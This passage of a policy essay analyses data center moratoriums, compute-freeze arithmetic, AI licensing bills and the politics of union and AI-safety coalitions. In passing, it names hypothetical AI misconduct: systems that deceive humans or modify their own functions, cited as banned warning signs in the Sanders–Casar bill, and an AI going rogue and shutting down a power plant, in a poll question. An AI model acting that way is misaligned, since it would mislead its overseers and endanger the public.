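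Other proposals would let construction continue on stricter terms. Landsman plans a single large bill on electricity costs, water, secrecy agreements and farmland. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, recommends that sites using 100 megawatts or more pay the full extra cost of supplying them, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. If voters mainly object to higher electricity bills, such rules could satisfy many of them without limiting compute, as job protections would under the deployment argument.

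### How far training could grow during a freeze

Suppose a national moratorium passes when a developer has 100 units of compute, 40 for training and 60 for inference. Before the moratorium, its training compute was growing fivefold a year.

The developer can still double its training by reducing inference from 60 units to 20. Doubling took about five months at the earlier rate (log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years), so the freeze need not slow training during that time. The freeze would affect the phone company sooner, because the developer would have less inference to sell and could charge more for it. In this case, a moratorium would protect call center jobs before it limited training.

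Several other sources of growth could help the developer. The table covers each one separately, with the developer's service to customers unchanged unless otherwise noted.

| Change during the freeze | Units for training | Months of earlier growth |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce inference from 60 units to 20 | 80 | 5.2 |
| Stop inference altogether | 100 | 6.8 |
| Finish permitted sites that add 50 units | 90 | 6.0 |
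| Serve the same requests with half the compute | 70 | 4.2 |
| Replace all chips with ones twice as fast for the same power | 140 | 9.3 |

The last three together would give the developer 300 units. Customers would need only 30, leaving 270 for training, equal to about 14 months of growth. A one-year pause that exempted permitted projects and allowed new chips might therefore cause no delay, though these figures are illustrative and replacing every chip would be expensive.

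Sanders's bill would close most of these routes. Sites under construction could not proceed. Replacing chips would probably count as upgrading, since the definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, but the bill doesn't define the line between repair and upgrading. The developer could still serve customers more efficiently and then drop two-thirds of the remaining inference, which would give it 90 units for training, or six months of growth.

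After that, the limit would become severe. Without a freeze, the developer would have 200 units for training after one year and 1,000 after two. With only 90, it would have 45 percent of that amount after one year and 9 percent after two. By comparison, a developer that permanently lost half its customers to restrictions on AI use would fall about ten months behind in the model with b at 0.5, and then continue to grow. A two-year national moratorium would limit training much more than any tax or workplace law discussed so far.

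Developers differ in how much slack they have. OpenAI already uses about half its compute for research and training, so it could at most double that share, which again equals five months. Anthropic uses about two-thirds for research, training and internal use, so it would gain only about three months even if it stopped serving outside users. Either company could also enlarge its biggest run by cutting experiments. A rich developer could rent chips from firms using them for other purposes, since a freeze fixes the country's total compute, not each company's share.

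Better training methods would continue to raise what each unit of compute achieves. If they doubled it every year, the developer's effective training compute would have grown tenfold a year before the freeze (5 × 2) and would grow twofold a year afterwards. The developer would then need about three years and four months to make the progress it had previously made in one year. The slowdown might be greater, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also use compute.

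The effect on foreign sites is the hardest to judge. A state moratorium would not restrict them. Sanders's export clause would block new American chips for most countries, as few if any have the laws the bill demands, but it would not shut down chips that are already abroad. Many AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban's effect on shipments to third countries would depend on how far American export law applies to foreign-made goods. According to TPM, Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers overseas, which would make building there less attractive even without the clause.

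### A moratorium as leverage

Some supporters want a moratorium mainly for what they could get in exchange for ending it. A developer now loses nothing when Congress fails to pass an AI law, but during a moratorium it would lose compute with every month of inaction, so it would have a reason to help negotiate one. Pallone has used this threat, arguing that construction should halt unless data centers have guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Local governments do something similar when they use a pause to write permanent rules, as Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* describes. Developers have also sued, and several jurisdictions have since rescinded or replaced their moratoriums.

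The compute calculation suggests that this pressure would build slowly. For the first few months, a developer could keep expanding training by reallocating the compute it already had, and it might prefer to wait. Abbott's pause in Texas lasted only a few months, and Hawking reports no clear findings from the investigation that was supposed to come before the pause ended.

Leverage also tends to produce the concession that the other side can make most easily. AI companies can promise to pay for their electricity far more easily than they can promise that nobody will lose a job. In New Mexico, Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, an early advocate of a moratorium, already suspects that colleagues who once backed Project Jupiter now support a moratorium so they can weaken the rules that follow. If a national moratorium ended in a bargain, the condition on job displacement would probably be one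 of the first dropped, since residents could get lower bills and cleaner water without it, and developers would then regain their compute.

Economists and others object that a moratorium is poorly targeted. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist quoted by Newsweek, thinks electricity customers have a legitimate complaint but calls a nationwide halt blunt and costly. He would make data center developers bear the extra costs of the power they need. The criticism is fair if the problem is electricity and, for different reasons, if the problem is frontier training. A moratorium restricts a hospital's new servers along with an AI developer's, while an AI developer with plenty of existing compute could still train a more dangerous model. A rule on large training runs would affect far fewer companies, but a moratorium would be easier to enforce because local authorities already issue building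 permits and can check for construction without inspecting any computation.

People who care mainly about AI safety have another reason to hesitate. The moratorium's Senate sponsor caucuses with the Democrats, all nine House cosponsors named in June are Democrats, and candidates have just used the issue to defeat Republicans. Each party already distrusts the other's proposals. When Senate Republicans advanced a bill on data centers' electricity costs, Democratic senator Chris Murphy called it "fakery". If Republicans come to see limits on compute as a Democratic campaign theme, a later proposal to limit dangerous training could lose votes it needs. Hawley and Marshall show that this has not fully happened, and most Republican voters don't want a data center nearby either. But their objection to a local building may not extend to a training run in another state.

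## Licensing, pre-release review and calls for a development pause

A rule written for frontier developers would bind only a handful of companies and would not apply to the hospital's servers. Anger over jobs could help such a rule pass a legislature, but first people with different complaints would have to blame the same few AI companies, and a lawmaker would have to combine those complaints in one bill. AI safety organisations could provide the technical text, and unions could provide the votes that safety organisations lack.

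### Permission to train and permission to release

Licensing limits training only if the developer needs permission before training starts. At that point there is no model to test, so officials must judge the developer's plans, including how much compute it will use and when it will stop to run tests. In a release review, evaluators can test the model itself, but by then the developer has finished training it and may already be using it for research.

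A release review can still reduce training by delaying sales. Suppose a model sells for twelve months before a better one replaces it, and a review takes up the first three. The developer loses a quarter of the model's sales. With b at 0.5, as in the earlier budget calculations, its best training budget falls by 44 percent (1 − 0.75²). This assumes the replacement arrives on schedule. If every developer must wait three months, the replacement is late too, so each model still sells for about a year and the lasting effect on training is much smaller.

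### Anger at AI companies

Many Americans are angry at AI companies, but pollsters rarely ask whether they want licensing. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states. Seventy-one percent of voters called AI a big threat or concerning, and 44 percent agreed with a quotation from Senator Josh Hawley, shown without his name, that AI is "against the working man". Toscano is the speaker who urged conservatives to give unions a hearing, and his institute campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws.

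Fewer feared for their own jobs. Twenty-seven percent were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and 47 percent were not worried at all. Voters with degrees were less worried than others, even though today's AI is better at office work than at most manual work.

About 80 percent of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 69 percent supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. The policy offered for job losses was a reporting requirement for employers, which 76 percent supported. The results include no question on licensing or training. A company that expects large fines may train its models differently, but liability does not require it to get permission before it starts training.

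Politicians have good reasons to direct anger over jobs at AI developers. Leicht told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that even a small, local case of displacement would become a national story because it fits existing messages about technology oligarchs. AI executives supply some of the material for these messages. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), by the journalist Jasmine Sun, describes a Bernie Sanders video that consists largely of executives' own statements. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause in AI development, quoting their safety pledges, according to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026).

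Sun also gives a reason why office workers might blame developers more than factory workers did. In an interview with Qureshi, she says that unions negotiated much of twentieth-century factory automation and tied higher wages to higher productivity. Most office workers have no union or comparable way to bargain. This weakens the deployment argument's premise that workers already have remedies at work. But the reactions Sun describes are mostly data center protests, booing at graduations and occasional violence. They show that people want some influence over AI, not that they want training runs to require a license.

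### SB 1047 and the performers' union

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is the best-documented case of a union backing a rule on frontier training. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

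Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Lost jobs did not count as critical harm. The bill was not a licensing law, since no agency had to approve a training run.

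Safety organisations helped to write and promote the bill. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth-led group. A third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed income, and was particularly interested in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers, took no part while the bill was before the Legislature. After it passed, the union wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2024, urging him to sign it and warning of the danger of AI-assisted deepfakes. The Service Employees International Union also supported the bill. Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, told Newsom in a separate letter that the bill was about protecting everyone, not artists in particular.

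Most of the AI industry opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren had urged a veto, and that more than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies had signed a letter supporting the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Meeting this objection would have shifted regulation from the model towards its use.

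That same month, Newsom visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. One requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a replica, and the other protects performers who have died. The union had supported both.

SB 1047 shows that a union can support rules on training, but it is weak evidence that fear for jobs leads unions to do so. SAG-AFTRA backed the bill too late to help it through the Legislature, and the public arguments were about deepfakes and catastrophe. Deepfakes threaten performers' livelihoods, so concern about them is hard to separate from fear for jobs in this case, but workers such as call center agents have less reason to worry about unauthorised copies of their faces.

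### Licensing and testing in the Senate

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed both a licensing system and compulsory testing. Under their 2023 framework, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a license from an independent oversight body. To keep it, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report serious incidents. The framework's only provision on jobs was for the body to monitor AI's effects on employment, and a company would not lose its license because customers used its model to replace workers.

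Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 dropped the license. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The program would study harms including loss of control, threats to infrastructure and damage to healthy labor markets. It could use the results to propose stricter rules, but the bill does not require systems to pass the tests before release, so a developer could still sell a model that seemed likely to displace many workers.

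Hawley also sponsors the bill on quarterly reports of AI layoffs. Asked about the risks of AI in February 2026, he put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. So even a senator who worries about both jobs and advanced models has responded to job losses mostly by proposing duties for employers. He could combine the two bills, but each now has its own supporters and a separate path through Congress.

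### What union leaders asked for in April 2026

On 16 April 2026 the leaders of several large unions joined Sanders at the Capitol to warn about AI. Wilkins's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* reports that they renewed Sanders's call for a pause on AI development until safety nets existed for displaced workers. If so, this would be the clearest case of unions seeking a training limit to protect jobs.

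Other accounts do not support that description. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), which Wilkins used as a source, describes a moratorium on data centers and attributes the proposal to Sanders. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* does the same, as does the account by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), whose president spoke at the event. The union leader who came closest to calling for a pause was Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union, who said "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". She did not specify whether she meant training, data centers or the use of AI at airlines.

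The other speakers mostly wanted workers to have more influence and a larger share of the gains. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers has pressed for a 32-hour week. Randi Weingarten of the AFT asked why unions should have to handle a national problem "contract by contract". Her complaint suggests that workplace agreements may not satisfy unions, though a national rule for employers might.

Two months later, at the convention of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, several leaders said they did not support the data center moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, president of its Massachusetts branch, argued that hospitals and universities would need the data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, so union leaders can evidently agree to oppose Big Tech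 without agreeing to stop construction.

AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for worker input before deployment, during research and development, as well as in bargaining with employers. This input might change what a developer builds, but it doesn't cap training. For example, a developer could invite call center agents to advise on a help-desk product and still train its next model on schedule.

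Unions and safety groups have also jointly asked Congress for a strong federal AI framework, in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-backed think tank. The signatories include the AFL-CIO, the AFT, and the AI policy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* sets out the Economic Policy Institute's more detailed proposals, written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others, on unemployment insurance and collective bargaining. Labor's own contribution to the alliance, however, is mostly about what happens to workers after a model is finished.

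### Jobs in Sanders's speeches and in his bills

Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would regulate frontier development far more directly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans to a new department before development and get federal approval before deployment. The first requirement would amount to a license to train only if the department could reject the plans. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Sanders and Casar's summary lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

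That summary contains no provision on jobs, and neither does the list in the sponsors' announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders does mention jobs when he speaks about the subject. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI's growth could eliminate "many millions of jobs", but said his greatest concern was the future of the human race, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he will reintroduce the bill in January.

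His data center bill, by contrast, makes job protection a condition for ending the moratorium. Construction unions might accept the superintelligence bill more easily, since it would not stop work on existing sites. But the endorsements reported by the Los Angeles Times came from AI company employees and outside experts, so they do not show that workers elsewhere think the bill would protect their own jobs.

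### The frontier laws that passed

State laws for frontier developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must adopt safety frameworks, report critical incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which partly covers the internal deployment that job protections miss. The law doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

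Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Anthropic endorsed it. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so mass unemployment would not qualify.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that would have barred the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's before signing it. The Illinois bill's yearly audits would add a check on whether developers follow their frameworks, but this falls far short of requiring a license.

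| Measure | Before training | Before release | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol and shutdown ability | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Not a critical harm |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | License for developers | Testing | Effects monitored |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No limit | Compulsory federal testing | Labor markets studied |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Pause, then plans filed in advance | Federal approval | In speeches, not in the summary |
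| SB 53 (enacted) | No limit | Published report | Not a catastrophic risk |

The pattern fits the deployment argument fairly well. Sponsors of the measures that affect training mainly want to prevent catastrophes, and the provisions on employment are mostly requests for studies. Job politics may still have made legislators more willing to act against AI companies, but that influence would not be visible in the text of a bill.

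### Allies who want different remedies

An alliance against AI companies includes people with conflicting interests. Building trades and other unions are already split over data centers, and Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. Wilkins notes that the AFT, whose president spoke beside Sanders, has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

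Labor also lacks a single demand comparable to a pause. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and workers, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy should be. He added that Sanders's warnings about human extinction alienated some people on the labor left. Many of them think companies exaggerate what AI can do, while safety advocates worry because they expect it to do much more.

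The two camps have also competed in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported her opponent, Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. At a London protest organised by the safety group Pause AI and a left-leaning group, one safety-minded participant complained that most speeches expressed generic hostility to technology companies.

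Such disagreements need not prevent a joint bill. Legislators often combine measures that no single group would choose, and a union that wants layoff notices can back a release review in return for safety advocates' support. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a protest outside AI companies' San Francisco offices in March, deliberately asked only that each company commit to pausing if the others did. About 200 people came, compared with around 25 at similar earlier protests. The narrow demand made agreement easier, but a turnout of 200 is still small enough that safety advocates need allies.

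### Large firms, milder bills and voluntary reviews

Licensing could protect the companies it is meant to restrain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May 2023, which made smaller developers suspicious. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.2 percent to that of a $10 billion run. A high licensing threshold would exempt most small developers, though a company trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually have to cross it. Unions that want to break up large technology companies might dislike a license that makes competition harder.

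Regulators cannot reliably recall a model once people have copied its weights. In early December Amazon unveiled Ergo, a large model that customers can modify and run on their own hardware, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). Review before release is more valuable for such models, but developers whose business depends on them will also fight it harder.

Companies can weaken a proposal by backing a milder one. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified support and later endorsed the less demanding SB 53, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Wiener might reply that a weak law is better than a veto, since the state can strengthen it once officials have the reports. More recently, some executives have asked for limits that go beyond disclosure. Phillips reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself and said Anthropic would delay the initial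 training of its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

These proposals come closer to a training limit than almost anything unions have requested, and their stated purpose is to keep control of AI. In return, the companies want a rule that also binds their rivals. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. A union could support such a rule, but it would be joining a campaign that began without it.

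Federal policy could still block or replace stronger rules. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Politicians who oppose compulsory review can now point to this voluntary process as an alternative. Casar counters that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on its own risk tolerance.

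Preemption would have a larger effect, because it could cancel state laws that already exist. Worker organisations have been more active on this issue. In the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, the federation's president and state labor leaders press for state safeguards. Preemption is also unpopular. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, and found that in strongly Republican states, voters of both parties turned against Republicans who supported preemption. Congressional leaders had already failed twice to attach preemption to other bills. Defending the states' right to regulate may be the most useful thing unions have done for frontier safety laws, even though they want that right mainly for workplace rules.

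### Whether safety advocates should join

Safety advocates disagree about whether to build a broad popular movement, and Leicht had earlier described every option as risky. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress is bound to legislate on AI and that organised constituencies will shape the result. He argues that protests large enough to matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few unaccountable executives and investors hold too much power.

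John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, agrees that advocates have to start from other people's concerns. A 2025 survey by the research group Seismic gives him some support. It found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. If few people will vote on that issue alone, advocates may need a coalition to get it into a bill.

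Leicht draws the opposite conclusion. He fears that a movement taking on everyone's complaints will drop extinction risk when it negotiates, because the causes that attract crowds do not necessarily make good policy. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Sherman's career illustrates the danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI labs as a proper reaction. He later said he regretted the wording.

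Sun takes a position between the two. She told Qureshi that advocates could waste effort on popular causes, but that broad politics and precise policymaking can coexist, with a mass movement creating pressure to act and specialists writing the rules. SB 1047 came about in roughly this way, but without a mass movement, and the unions joined late.

Leicht's worry is more convincing about the final negotiation than about the campaign. If a bill contained layoff notices, wage insurance and a licensing requirement for AI training, developers could offer to accept the first two if the sponsors dropped the third. Union negotiators could present that deal to the phone company's agents as a victory, and safety advocates would have few votes of their own to stop them. For McCoy's strategy to work, unions would therefore need more than an enemy in common with safety advocates. They would have to believe,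 before the bargaining starts, that the license protects their members too, for example because the next model could do the complaints work to which the company has just moved its agents.
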